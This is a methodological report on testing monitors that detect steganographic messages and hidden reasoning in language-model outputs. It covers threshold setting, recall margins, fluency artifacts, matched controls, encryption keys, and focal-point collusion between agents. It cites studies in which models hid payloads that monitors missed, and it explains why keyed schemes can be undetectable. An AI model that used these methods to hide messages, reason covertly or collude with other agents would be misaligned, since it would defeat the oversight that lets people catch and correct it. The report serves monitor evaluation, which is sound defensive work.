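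### Messages and hidden reasoning need separate tests

*NEST* found a similar split with a different method. Karpov asked 34 models to hide a sequence of numbers in the first letters of sentences while answering an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did best. On sequences of four digits, it got 92 per cent of the numbers right and the whole sequence right 54 per cent of the time. On eight separate single digits, it made no mistakes.

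To test hidden reasoning, Karpov gave five models arithmetic problems, equations and mazes that they could solve by writing out the steps but usually not by answering immediately. An attempt succeeded if the model answered correctly without being flagged by the monitor, on a problem that it failed both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The full stops give a model extra computation without letting it record anything. No model succeeded more than 11 per cent of the time on any type of problem, and most success rates were zero.

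In *NEST*, Karpov concluded that prompting cannot yet make leading models reason steganographically. GPT-5.5's result on the knapsack task shows that this conclusion was too general, although *NEST* did not test that model or that kind of cover. Every model in *NEST* also failed to hide numbers in the spaces between words, whereas Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned five models to do so. This difference may be because Karpov relied on prompts and required the models to convert each digit into binary first. Neither study covers models released after July 2026.

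*NEST* also shows why a single score for both behaviours would mislead. Karpov used the same monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for both tasks. In the number-hiding task, it missed at least 88 per cent of the texts from the three leading models examined in detail. In the reasoning task, it flagged most of the texts from any model that solved an appreciable share of the problems. However, many models ignored the instruction to hide their reasoning and solved the problem openly, so the higher detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor can catch reasoning that is actually disguised.

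A test set for hidden messages can consist of ordinary answers in which a program has hidden payloads using a known scheme, with a check that each payload is there. A test set for steganographic reasoning needs the kinds of cover text in which models have managed such reasoning, such as lists of arbitrary choices, and evidence that the model used what it wrote. It would be easier to have a program insert correct running totals into these covers, but the texts might not resemble a model's own. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer in the knapsack task, the larger Qwen model's texts had an average suspicion score of 5.2. The smaller model, which they had rewarded for each hidden value, finished at 1.2 with the same scheme.

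## How is a monitor scored on such messages?

Most monitors give each text a number, such as the suspicion scores from 1 to 10 that Schulz and colleagues collected, and testers choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of messages without a payload that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags every message has a recall of 100 per cent but can't distinguish messages that carry a payload from those that don't.

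A sound test fixes the monitor's false-positive rate before measuring recall. The researcher confirms that the intended receiver can decode each message, collects innocent texts from the setting where the monitor will work, and uses those texts to set the threshold that gives the chosen rate. The researcher then reports recall at that threshold with a margin of error.

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) had two small open models write 160 answers on ten topics and tried to hide a payload in each answer by three methods. In the rank method, a key divides the model's eight most likely next tokens into a group for 0 and a group for 1, so every token carries a bit. The synonym method swaps words and carries one to four bits in a whole answer. The third method inserts invisible characters that carry eight bits. The monitor combined a program that searches for invisible characters with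 a statistical classifier, which relied mainly on the probability that two other language models assigned to the text.

### Confirming that the message is there

If a text in the test set is supposed to hide a message but doesn't, a monitor that doesn't flag it is correct but is scored as having missed a message. If 20 of 100 supposedly encoded texts hide nothing, a perfect monitor would get a recall of only 80 per cent. Dimgba and Williams planned 480 messages and kept 423, after checking that a program could recover the exact payload from each. Of the rest, 52 failed because the answer had no suitable word to swap. They then scored the monitor on the 104 answers that could carry all three kinds of message, which makes the methods comparable but leaves out answers where synonyms are hard to place.

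The previous section showed that models are unreliable decoders. Some are also much better than others. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts with messages hidden in word lengths. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one, so a researcher who used Claude as the receiver would have discarded almost the whole set.

A receiver can also succeed when nothing is hidden. In a wider test by Tailor and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recovered 9.3 per cent of the messages it had written, but nearly three-quarters of the recovered messages appeared word for word in the text. A monitor that flagged them would be credited with detecting hidden messages that were in plain view. When the scheme is known, evaluators can avoid both problems by using a program to reverse it and searching the text for the payload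 in plain words.

### Setting the threshold on innocent text

To set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a researcher can score 1,000 innocent texts, sort the scores, and put the threshold between the tenth highest and the eleventh. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this rule for monitoring groups of AI agents. It also calls for reporting recall at false-positive rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent, and the number of false alarms per 1,000 messages. The paper is a plan for an experiment, and the figures in its results tables are placeholders.

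The rule works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that future innocent texts will resemble the sample. A threshold set on travel advice may be far too low for an AI agent's log files, which are full of strings that look meaningless. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, faced this problem at OpenAI when they tested whether monitors could recognise misbehaviour from a model's output. The monitors raised many false alarms in several test environments. The researchers had not set thresholds on ordinary production traffic, where they expected fewer false alarms. They added that false alarms had not been a big obstacle for similar monitors on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but called this evidence anecdotal.

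The number of innocent texts limits how low a false-alarm rate a test can verify. Dimgba and Williams aimed for 1 per cent, and on topics held out from training and threshold setting, the monitor flagged one of 104 innocent answers, or 0.96 per cent. That result is compatible with true rates from about 0.02 to 5 per cent, so it doesn't show that the monitor met the target. Checking a target of 0.1 per cent would take thousands of innocent texts. The innocent texts should also be as similar as possible to the test messages apart from the payload, or the monitor may react to some other difference.

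### Recall and its margin of error

Dimgba and Williams also tried a looser threshold, chosen to maximise F1. F1 is a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The table shows what the monitor flagged at each threshold.

| Hiding method | Hidden bits per text | Flagged at strict threshold | Flagged at loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | about 60 or 250 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
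| Synonym | 1 to 4 | 1 of 104 | at least 72 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 8 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| None (clean answers) | 0 | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

Overall recall at the strict threshold was 50 per cent, but this average depends on the mix of messages in the test. If Dimgba and Williams had left out the invisible characters, which a simple search finds every time, recall would have been 25 per cent. Evaluations should therefore report recall separately for each scheme, along with the size of the payload. A rank message changes the choice of nearly every token, while a synonym message changes only a few words, so the difference in recall may partly reflect how much the sender hid.

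Each figure also needs a confidence interval. For the rank method, 51 out of 104 gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 40 to 59 per cent. Schulz and colleagues report 90 per cent intervals, which are narrower for the same data, so their widths are not directly comparable with those of 95 per cent intervals. Dimgba and Williams's 160 original answers came from only 20 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. When Dimgba and Williams calculated intervals for their other measures, they kept the different versions of each answer together but treated answers to the same prompt as independent, so those intervals may be too narrow.

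A perfect score has a margin of error too. Suppose a monitor catches all 100 hidden messages in a test. If its true miss rate were 3 per cent, the probability of no misses would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 4.8 per cent. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. In general, the upper bound p after n messages and no misses satisfies

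(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A developer who wants to show that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 messages without a miss. The bound applies only to messages like those in the test, so 3,000 messages from one scheme family provide no such assurance about another.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a monitor flags none of 100 innocent texts, its false-positive rate could still be 3 per cent.

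### When hidden messages are rare

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and it checks one million messages, 10 of which hide something. It flags 9 of those 10 and about 10,000 of the other 999,990, so fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts are real.

With a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent and the same recall, the monitor still produces 9 true alerts but only about 100 false ones, so about one alert in twelve is true. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the total review time falls from about 830 hours to nine.

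Writing π for the share of messages that hide something, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When hidden messages are rare, the false alerts in the denominator far outnumber the true ones unless F is about as small as π. Dimgba and Williams cite Stefan Axelsson, who applied this argument to computer intrusion alarms in 2000.

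The problem is easy to miss on a test set because hidden messages are so common there. Three-quarters of the texts that Dimgba and Williams scored contained one. At the strict threshold, the monitor produced 156 true alerts and one false one, so more than 99 per cent of its alerts were true. On the million messages in the example, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 5 true alerts and about 9,600 false ones.

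The example is also optimistic in keeping recall at 90 per cent while the threshold becomes a hundred times stricter. In the table, when the false-positive rate fell by a factor of 35, recall fell from 100 to 49 per cent on rank messages and from at least 69 per cent to 1 per cent on synonym messages.

The number of false alerts an operator can accept depends on what happens after a flag. In Dimgba and Williams's system, a program stripped invisible characters from the answers that contained them, and a model rewrote the other flagged answers to destroy any hidden message. Nobody had to review the alerts, but at the loose threshold the model rewrote about a third of the legitimate answers.

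### What the monitor is told

A monitor that receives "Maria emailed everyone twice" with no warning will almost certainly not flag it. If its instructions mention that the text may contain hidden content, it might check the first letters. If they mention first letters, it will find MEET immediately. But if "Maria" is a private codeword for a place, the monitor could know that names stand for places and still be unable to tell whether "Maria" does.

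A recall of 80 per cent cannot be interpreted without knowing which of these conditions the monitor was tested under, because each measures something different. A test without a warning measures what a monitor would notice in ordinary review, and a test with a general warning measures what a suspicious reader would find. Naming the scheme family tests whether the monitor can search for a known technique, such as Base64 in web addresses. Giving the monitor the whole scheme except the key tests whether the key alone keeps the message hidden, which is how cryptographers normally judge a system.

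The researcher also has to reset the threshold for each condition. A warning can raise a monitor's suspicion scores for all text, including innocent text. If the threshold stays the same, recall rises and the warning appears to have improved detection, even if the monitor is no better at telling hidden messages from innocent text.

Small differences in the wording of a monitor's prompt can change what an experiment tests. When Schulz and colleagues supplied the hiding scheme, they asked the monitor about material that did not serve the task and did not mention secrets. When the models designed their own schemes for hiding information in an ordinary answer, the researchers told the monitor to look for things such as hidden encoded information. The monitor also read the complete answer in some experiments and only the opening in others. Suspicion scores from these experiments are therefore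 not directly comparable.

Training examples also give a monitor information about the schemes. Dimgba and Williams did not describe the schemes to their classifier, but they trained it on messages made by all three methods. Its results belong with those of monitors that have information about the scheme family, even though it was tested on new topics.

The monitor has to be told the same thing about texts with a payload as about texts without one. Guan and colleagues did this in tests where they asked a monitor whether a hint had influenced a model's answer. They told the monitor that the model had received the hint even when it hadn't. Otherwise the monitor could have used its instructions to identify the answers given without a hint.

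### What each measure conceals

Of the common measures, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the closest to what an operator needs, but it describes only one threshold. It doesn't show whether the 103 synonym messages that the monitor missed at the strict threshold scored close to it or scored like ordinary messages.

The area under the curve, or AUC, covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For synonym messages, the AUC was 0.725, which suggests a moderately useful monitor, but the monitor caught only one of the 104 at the strict 1 per cent threshold. A message that scores higher than most innocent texts can contribute to a good AUC, but it has to score higher than nearly all of them to pass that threshold. Dimgba and Williams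 also trained a classifier on synonym messages alone, and its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.738.

An AUC can also fall below 0.5. Tailor and colleagues found this for eight combinations of model and encoding rule when they had models judge how suspicious texts were. For messages that GPT-5.4-mini hid in the first letters of sentences, the AUC was 0.218, so the innocent texts usually looked more suspicious than the encoded ones. An AUC this low does not mean the messages are undetectable, because reversing the scores would give 0.782. The monitor was reacting to some difference between the two groups, but that difference may have had nothing to do with the payload, because Tailor and colleagues did not match the innocent answers to the encoded ones task by task.

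Schulz and colleagues measured how inconspicuous the texts were by their mean suspiciousness, which does not show how the scores are spread. A set of messages that all score 3 has the same mean, within rounding, as a set in which 78 per cent score 1 and 22 per cent score 10. If the monitor flags scores above 3, it catches none of the first set and 22 per cent of the second. A ten-point scale also allows so few thresholds that none may give a false-positive rate close to the one a researcher wants.

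In OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, Guan and colleagues multiply the true-positive rate (recall) by the true-negative rate, which is the share of innocent texts that the monitor correctly passes. They wanted to compare models that misbehave at different rates, and F1 changes with those rates even if the monitor stays the same. F1 can also give a useless monitor a high score. On Dimgba and Williams's test set, where their actual monitor had an F1 of 0.893, a monitor that flagged everything would get 0.857, but it would score zero on OpenAI's measure.

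A monitor that flags half of all texts at random scores 0.25 on this measure (0.5 × 0.5), while one that flags 1 per cent at random scores only about 0.01. A monitor with a recall of 20 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent scores 0.198, which is below the 0.25 baseline even though it flags hidden messages twenty times as often as innocent ones.

The product also changes little with the number of false alerts, which matters most when hidden messages are rare. In the example with one million messages, it is 0.891 for the monitor with 10,000 false alerts and 0.900 for the one with 100. For the synonym messages in the table, it is about 0.01 at the strict threshold and 0.46 at the loose one, so the loose threshold scores higher even though it flags a third of clean answers.

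Guan and colleagues adapted the measure where they lacked reliable labels. In one group of tests, the monitor must identify which theorem a model used to solve a problem. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to use the theorem, so there are no reliable negative examples. The researchers therefore set the true-negative rate to 1, which reduces the score to recall. A monitor could maximise recall by always reporting that the theorem was used, so the researchers checked for this separately with negative examples written by hand.

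In the tests with hints, nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks a particular answer 25 per cent of the time without a hint and 85 per cent of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so a monitor gets full marks for recall if it flags 60/85, or about 71 per cent, of the answers that match the hint. But if the model follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, the monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks. Tests with hand-built messages don't need this adjustment, because the researcher knows which texts carry a payload.

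## Is the monitor catching the hidden message or the odd writing?

A monitor can score well on hand-built messages without detecting anything hidden. Encoding often makes text awkward, and the monitor may be reacting to this awkwardness, which is called a fluency artifact. Fluency artifacts make scores hard to interpret, because innocent text can also be awkward and a better encoding scheme may leave the text fluent.

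### How encoding changes a text

A payload limits which words the writer can use, and this does more harm at some points in a sentence than at others. Dai and Cai compared two unfinished sentences. After "I like your", their language model's uncertainty about the next token was 11.2 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 2,350 equally likely tokens. After "It is on top", it was only 0.43 bits, because "of" was nearly certain. A payload that rules out "of" there will probably leave a strange phrase.

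Perplexity is the usual measure of this strangeness. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = 2^( −(1/n) · Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. Suppose a four-token text has the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of surprise, an average of 2.25, so the perplexity is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly five equally likely tokens. Now suppose the payload forces the sender to replace the first token with one that had a probability of 1/64, and the other probabilities stay the same. The average rises to 3.5 bits and the perplexity to 11.3, so one forced token in four has more than doubled it.

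Dimgba and Williams's monitor depended heavily on such effects. Ten of its classifier's 17 features measured the text's probability under two language models, including its perplexity and its share of very improbable tokens. Those ten alone gave an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.897 for all 17. This may help explain why the monitor caught far more rank messages than synonym messages, since a rank payload rules out the most likely token about half the time.

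Encoding can also affect a text's length. Under one rule that Tailor and colleagues tested, the letters of the message begin alternate sentences, so a six-letter word needs at least eleven sentences. If the innocent answers in the test are shorter, a monitor can do well just by flagging long answers. Dimgba and Williams removed this clue by giving each rank or synonym message the same number of tokens as the innocent answer it came from. Layout and spelling can also give a message away. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021) describes older schemes that hid bits in deliberate typing errors, such as "patty" for "party".

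Some artifacts come from how the sender runs the model. A receiver may need to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly, and one way to allow this is to run the model at higher numerical precision than usual. Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, found that a monitor with copies of the model at both precisions could tell the resulting comments from ordinary ones after reading enough of them. An operator who used the higher precision for innocent reasons would leave the same trace.

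### Testing four kinds of text instead of two

To tell whether a monitor is catching the hidden message or the odd writing, a test needs odd texts with no hidden message and fluent texts with one. The invented figures in this table show how often an imaginary monitor flags each kind of text.

| | With payload | Without payload |
|---|---|---|
| Odd writing | 92% | 88% |
| Fluent writing | 9% | 5% |

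The monitor mainly detects odd writing. Making the writing odd raises the flag rate by 83 percentage points, while adding a payload raises it by only four, whether the writing is odd or fluent. A researcher who compares only odd messages carrying payloads with fluent innocent texts cannot separate these effects, and will report a recall of 92 per cent at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which makes the monitor look good at catching hidden messages.

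The choice of innocent texts also changes how strongly a flag suggests a payload. The monitor flags odd messages with payloads about 18 times as often as fluent innocent texts (92/5), but only about 1.05 times as often as odd innocent texts (92/88). When the innocent texts are also odd, a flag is therefore almost no evidence of a payload.

Small tests can miss an effect of this size. With 100 texts in each cell, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between 92 and 88 per cent is about eight points either way, so the result would be compatible with no effect. With 1,000 texts in each cell, the margin is under three points.

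Published tests rarely fill all four cells. Dimgba and Williams compared each encoded answer with its unencoded original, which controls for topic and author, but they included no text that the encoder had processed without adding a payload. Schulz and colleagues came closer, because they tested their monitor on answers that opened with unrelated words as well as answers that opened with codewords. The monitor treated both as suspicious, as its instructions required, so neither result shows that it could recognise a payload.

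### Human-written covers and machine-written messages

The mismatch is especially serious when people wrote the innocent texts and a language model wrote the test messages. A classifier can then separate the two groups by detecting machine-written text, whether or not that text hides anything.

In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested two detectors on innocent sentences from film reviews and tweets and on sentences with hidden bits, generated by language models trained on the same collections. (Steganalysis is the detection of steganography.) This comparison was common at the time. The detectors classified about 89 to 96 per cent of sentences correctly, even though a typical tweet had only ten words. But the researchers did not include sentences that the same models had generated without hidden bits, so we cannot tell how much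 of the accuracy came from the hidden bits.

Yi and colleagues tested hidden payloads of one, two and three bits per word in film reviews, using one of the hiding methods. All six detectors became less accurate as the payload grew, and the accuracy of the best two fell from about 96 per cent to under 94. This suggests that much of their accuracy did not come from detecting the payload. If it had, larger payloads should have been easier to catch. Hiding more bits probably forced the generator to use a wider range of words, which made its sentences more like human ones.

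Comparing human text with machine text is nearly useless for testing a monitor of AI systems, since nearly all the text it reads comes from a machine. Dimgba and Williams avoided the problem by generating the innocent answers and the test messages with the same models. They also point out that a monitor that can tell human from machine text can't be assumed to find payloads, although they took some of their ideas for features from tools that tell the two kinds of text apart.

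### Natural-looking text can still be unusual

Some researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of good concealment. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*, for example, says that high perplexity indicates poor text that could expose a hidden message. But people's ordinary writing isn't especially predictable. In *Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that real news sentences had an average perplexity of about 186 when scored by an early OpenAI model. Sentences from one hiding method averaged 710. Texts from another averaged 47, which made them suspiciously predictable compared with real news.

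The hidden message probably didn't cause that smoothness. The method that averaged 47 is designed to leave the generating model's probabilities unchanged, so the same model's ordinary output should be just as smooth. The method's texts also averaged 100 tokens, while the news sentences had about 15 words, so a monitor could have separated the two groups by length alone.

In *VAE-Stega*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described a conflict between making text look natural to people and matching the statistics of human text, which they named the Psic effect. As Bihani and Rayz summarise it, a method that gets better at one tends to get worse at the other. Wu and colleagues, drawing on the same work, explain that people on social networks differ in age, background and style, so their sentences vary far more than the ones a language model rates most likely. A generator that always picks likely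 words produces sentences that seem fine to a reader but are too uniform as a group.

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, measured both sides of this conflict. They used perplexity for fluency and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the divergence in Cachin's definition, for statistical distance from innocent text. When they raised the payload of Yang and colleagues' method on film reviews from 2.0 to 3.2 bits per word, the sentences became less fluent (perplexity rose from 9.7 to 16.3) but statistically closer to innocent text (the divergence fell from 0.345 to 0.300).

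This conflict doesn't always occur, however. Lin and colleagues' own method gives the model samples of innocent text to imitate. When they raised its payload from 1.9 to 3.4 bits per word, perplexity rose from 8.8 to 45 and divergence rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.186. They warn against using either measure to rank different methods, but comparing settings of the same method is reasonable.

These experiments used models that are now old. In their 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues describe the field's focus shifting from text quality to engineering problems, as large language models have made fluent cover text easy to produce. A detector that did well on the clumsy sentences of 2021 may find little to detect in newer text.

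There is a theoretical argument that some trace must remain. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, considers a sender who rewrites a text M₁ as M₂, keeping its meaning and adding a payload P. The result is

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces a text and n is the combined length of the messages. Apart from a small correction, the rewritten text must be more complex by at least the complexity of the payload. No program can compute K in general, so Shportko used a score based on perplexity as a stand-in. In a preliminary experiment with 300 pairs, the score shifted by an amount that chance would produce less than once in a million times (t = 5.11).

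But a reliable average shift can be a weak signal for any single text. A t of 5.11 over 300 pairs corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences. If those differences follow a bell curve, the score moves in the predicted direction in only about 62 per cent of pairs. Unless the comparison texts were also rewritten, some of the shift could come from the rewriting itself. Detection is also harder for a monitor than in the experiment, because a monitor normally has only M₂ and can't measure an increase over the other text.

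*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), by contrast, gives mathematical bounds under which a model could hide large payloads while its perplexity stays within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. Its experiments hid only one bit per output token, so the larger payloads are theoretical. The two results are compatible because a payload can add complexity to a particular text and still leave it well within the normal variation between texts.

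### Matched controls

A matched control is a text made exactly like the test message but with no payload. It fills the "odd without payload" cell, and each family of schemes needs its own kind of control.

| Scheme family | Matched control | What could still reveal a payload |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic words | The same numbers of bold and italic words, placed at random | A pattern that decodes to readable text |
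| First letters of sentences | Sentences that begin with the same letters in shuffled order | A recognisable word |
| Synonym swaps | The same number of swaps, chosen at random | A pattern that decodes to readable text |
| Base64 strings | A random string of the same length in the same characters | Readable text after decoding |
| Topics from a codebook | The same topics equally often, chosen by chance | A link between the topics and what the receiver does |

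If the first-letter controls used random letters, many sentences would have to begin with letters like Q or X, and the controls would read more oddly than the real messages. Shuffling the message's own letters, such as MEET into TEME, keeps the difficulty about the same. Tailor and colleagues showed that this sort of editing is practical by replacing the entire hidden message in 49 texts. They checked that each new message was present and required a language model to give the text at least 7 out of 10 for keeping its visible meaning. The same procedure could produce controls if the replacement were a meaningless string.

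Encryption sets a limit on what this comparison can measure. Suppose a bold word stands for 1 and a plain word for 0, and the sender encrypts the payload first. The encrypted bits look like coin flips, so the bold words fall at random. The matched control also has bold words at random. A monitor that reads only the text has some probability f(x) of flagging each text x, and its overall flag rate is

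Σ P(x) · f(x)

If the distribution P is the same for messages and controls, the flag rates are the same for any f. The distributions match exactly if the key is random, has the same length as the payload, and is used only once. With ordinary encryption, they may differ slightly, but no monitor with a realistic amount of computing time could exploit the difference.

A gap of zero in such a test therefore doesn't show a fault in the monitor, since a perfect monitor would do no better. The monitor may still be useful, because hardly anyone puts random words in bold. Controls with random formatting test whether it can recognise a payload. To find out whether it is useful, the researcher also needs to test whether it can recognise the scheme, using a second set of controls that are odd for reasons common in the channel, such as heavy formatting, poor translation or truncated log entries.

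The same reasoning applies to Dimgba and Williams's results. They generated their payloads with a hash function, whose output looks random. Running the rank encoder on coin flips would have produced texts practically indistinguishable from their test messages. The 51 rank messages that the monitor caught at the strict threshold therefore show that it can often recognise the encoder's way of choosing tokens. This is useful as long as innocent systems in the same channel don't choose tokens similarly.

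Detection can fall to chance when the control texts come from the same model as the encoded ones. Wu and colleagues tested a method that hides the payload in the choice of keywords and has GPT-4 write the sentence. Three trained detectors classified between 49.2 and 51.6 per cent of texts correctly, where guessing gives 50. With 2,000 test texts, the margin of error is about two points, too wide to distinguish a true accuracy of 51 per cent from guessing. Fleshman compared encoded texts with honest samples from the same model and found that neither trained detectors nor a targeted statistical test could distinguish them. Fleshman also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient monitor without the key could do so, including monitors nobody has tried.

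### Strange wording that may be harmless

Monitors can also make the opposite mistake and treat odd text as evidence of a hidden message. The best-known examples of such text come from the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3, the working notes it produces before answering. Anwar and colleagues took the ambiguous o3 passage mentioned earlier from Schoen and colleagues (2025), and they cite that study and Jose (2025) for signs of non-standard language in the reasoning of leading models.

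Training can produce strange wording even when the model isn't hiding anything. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does little to keep the model's notes readable, and a verbal habit can persist because it doesn't lower the reward. Strange words might also be an innocent shorthand that helps the model.

Anwar and colleagues note that in much current work, researchers ask another language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. The model's answer can't establish whether strange wording is harmless, and there is no sample of reasoning known to be harmless to compare the trace with.

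Test sets can make this mistake worse. For example, Schulz and colleagues' codewords imitate words from o3's reasoning. A monitor trained on many such messages might learn to treat stray words of this kind as signs of a hidden message, and then flag o3's reasoning whether or not it hides anything. Researchers can avoid building in this assumption by leaving unexplained passages out of both the positive and the innocent examples and reporting separately how often the monitor flags them. Determining what the words do requires evidence from outside the text, such as whether changing them alters what a reader does next.

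### When oddness is still a useful alarm

Someone running a monitor might reply that the reason for a flag matters less than whether it helps find real problems. Current models often hide messages clumsily, so a monitor that catches clumsy writing will catch some hidden messages. It doesn't need to distinguish the hidden message from the odd writing if the two usually occur together.

This is a good reply if innocent text in the channel is rarely odd. The imaginary monitor in the two-by-two table flags 88 per cent of odd innocent texts and 5 per cent of fluent ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 5.8 per cent if one innocent text in a hundred is odd, and about 30 per cent if three in ten are. Oddness is therefore a better sign of a hidden message in polished customer-service replies than in the notes of an AI agent writing code.

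Flagging odd writing is also useful if the operator wants reasoning that people can read, because illegible notes are then a problem whether or not they hide anything. A sudden rise in strange wording after a change in training is worth investigating for the same reason, even if the cause turns out to be harmless.

The alarm can trigger an easy response, such as rewriting the flagged text, but this offers little protection against messages that read well. Dimgba and Williams destroyed 103 of the 104 synonym messages when they rewrote every answer, but only one when they rewrote just the answers that their monitor flagged at the strict threshold.

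## Does it matter whether sender and receiver share a key?

A shared key limits what a monitor could find, even in principle. If the sender and receiver agreed on a secret beforehand, the monitor can't recover the message by reasoning as the receiver does, so a keyed message tests whether the encoding leaves traces in the text that the monitor can detect. Without a key, the receiver has to work out the message from the text and what it already knows. The monitor could do the same, so a keyless message tests whether it can infer what the receiver infers.

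### What the monitor should know about the scheme

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Many people have to know how a system works, and replacing it is slow, but two correspondents can change a key in minutes. Kerckhoffs's principle now means judging a system by assuming the opponent knows everything about it except the key. To apply this to a test with hidden messages, the researcher gives the monitor the scheme, ideally including the encoding program, and withholds only the key.

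Suppose a sender shifts every letter of a word along the alphabet by a secret number of places, then writes a sentence whose words start with the resulting letters. With a shift of three, MEET becomes PHHW, and the sentence might be "Pat has had worries." A monitor given the scheme can try all 26 shifts. Only two of the results are English words, MEET and WOOD, and a longer message would almost always leave just one. The key has only 26 possible values (4.7 bits), so it offers hardly any protection.

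Now suppose the sender picks a separate random shift for every letter and never reuses them. This is a one-time pad. PHHW could stand for MEET, FLEE or any other four-letter word, and the monitor cannot work out which, however much computing power it has.

The key protects the content of the message, but the monitor may still notice that the text hides something. Random shifts make all 26 letters equally common at the start of words, so J, Q, X and Z together begin about 15 per cent of words, compared with about 1 per cent in ordinary English. A text of fifty words would contain around eight such words instead of one or none. Schemes that match the frequencies of ordinary text avoid this pattern, and some of them are provably undetectable with a good key.

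If the key is weak, the test measures codebreaking. In 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher a French military letter from 1809. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, the model started from one image and one prompt. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* adds that Astra sorted about 1,300 marks into 155 signs, several of which could stand for the same letter. Astra linked the letter to a partial key covering 33 letter values and used its own solver to fill in the rest, except for five signs that appear only once.

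The mathematician Claude Shannon showed why such a letter is vulnerable. A text normally determines its key once it is longer than about

H / D

letters, where H is the size of the key in bits and D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how many of the 4.7 bits per letter a reader could have predicted. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, H is about 730 bits. D is about 3 bits, so some 240 marks would be enough, and the letter had more than five times as many. By the same formula, 43 letters would determine a modern 128-bit key, but finding it would mean searching up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which no computer can do.

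A researcher who reports results on keyed messages should therefore give the key size and the type of cipher, and should draw new keys for the test texts. A classifier trained on thousands of texts with one key may learn the pattern that key produces. It would then do well on test texts that use the same key without being able to detect the same scheme under any other key.

### Choices that two parties make without talking

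In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people how they would meet someone in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out to both parties, and each expects the other to notice this. First letters are a natural focal point for hidden text because a reader who suspects a message will probably try them early.

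A focal point gives no protection against someone who thinks the way the two parties do. A detective who knew they had to meet could also go to Grand Central at noon.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, say that two AI agents must share a set of possible messages, an encoding rule and a decoding rule before they can communicate covertly. If their common knowledge contains exactly one choice of each, they can start immediately. Otherwise, they may be able to settle on the same choices through focal points. Common knowledge is a strict condition, because each agent must know the rule, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows this, and so on. In practice, weaker forms are often enough.

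Schemes with mathematical guarantees also require the agents to use the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and to have suitable keys or a one-time pad. Agents can't get a pad from focal points, because a good pad is random and a choice is focal only if others would also guess it. If two copies of a model settle on the same "random" number without talking, a third copy would probably pick it too.

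Agents that have never shared a secret can still agree on a key by using public-key cryptography. They exchange messages in full view and end up with a secret that an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute. The monitor would see this exchange unless the agents hid it too. Anything they send afterwards is a keyed message, and researchers should test it as one.

In 2024 much of this was still a forecast. Motwani and colleagues tested models on skills that covert communication requires, including finding simple focal points. They concluded that the models' steganographic abilities were limited but improving quickly, with GPT-4 well ahead of the others.

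### A game with a one-bit message

Two years later, *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) measured keyless communication with a word game. A model called the Sender receives two words, such as "custard" and "boxing", learns which is the target, and describes each. The Receiver, a separate instance of the same model with no memory of the Sender's work, reads the words and descriptions and names the target. Both know the rules, but neither gets suggestions about how to signal. The payload is one bit because there are only two possible answers.

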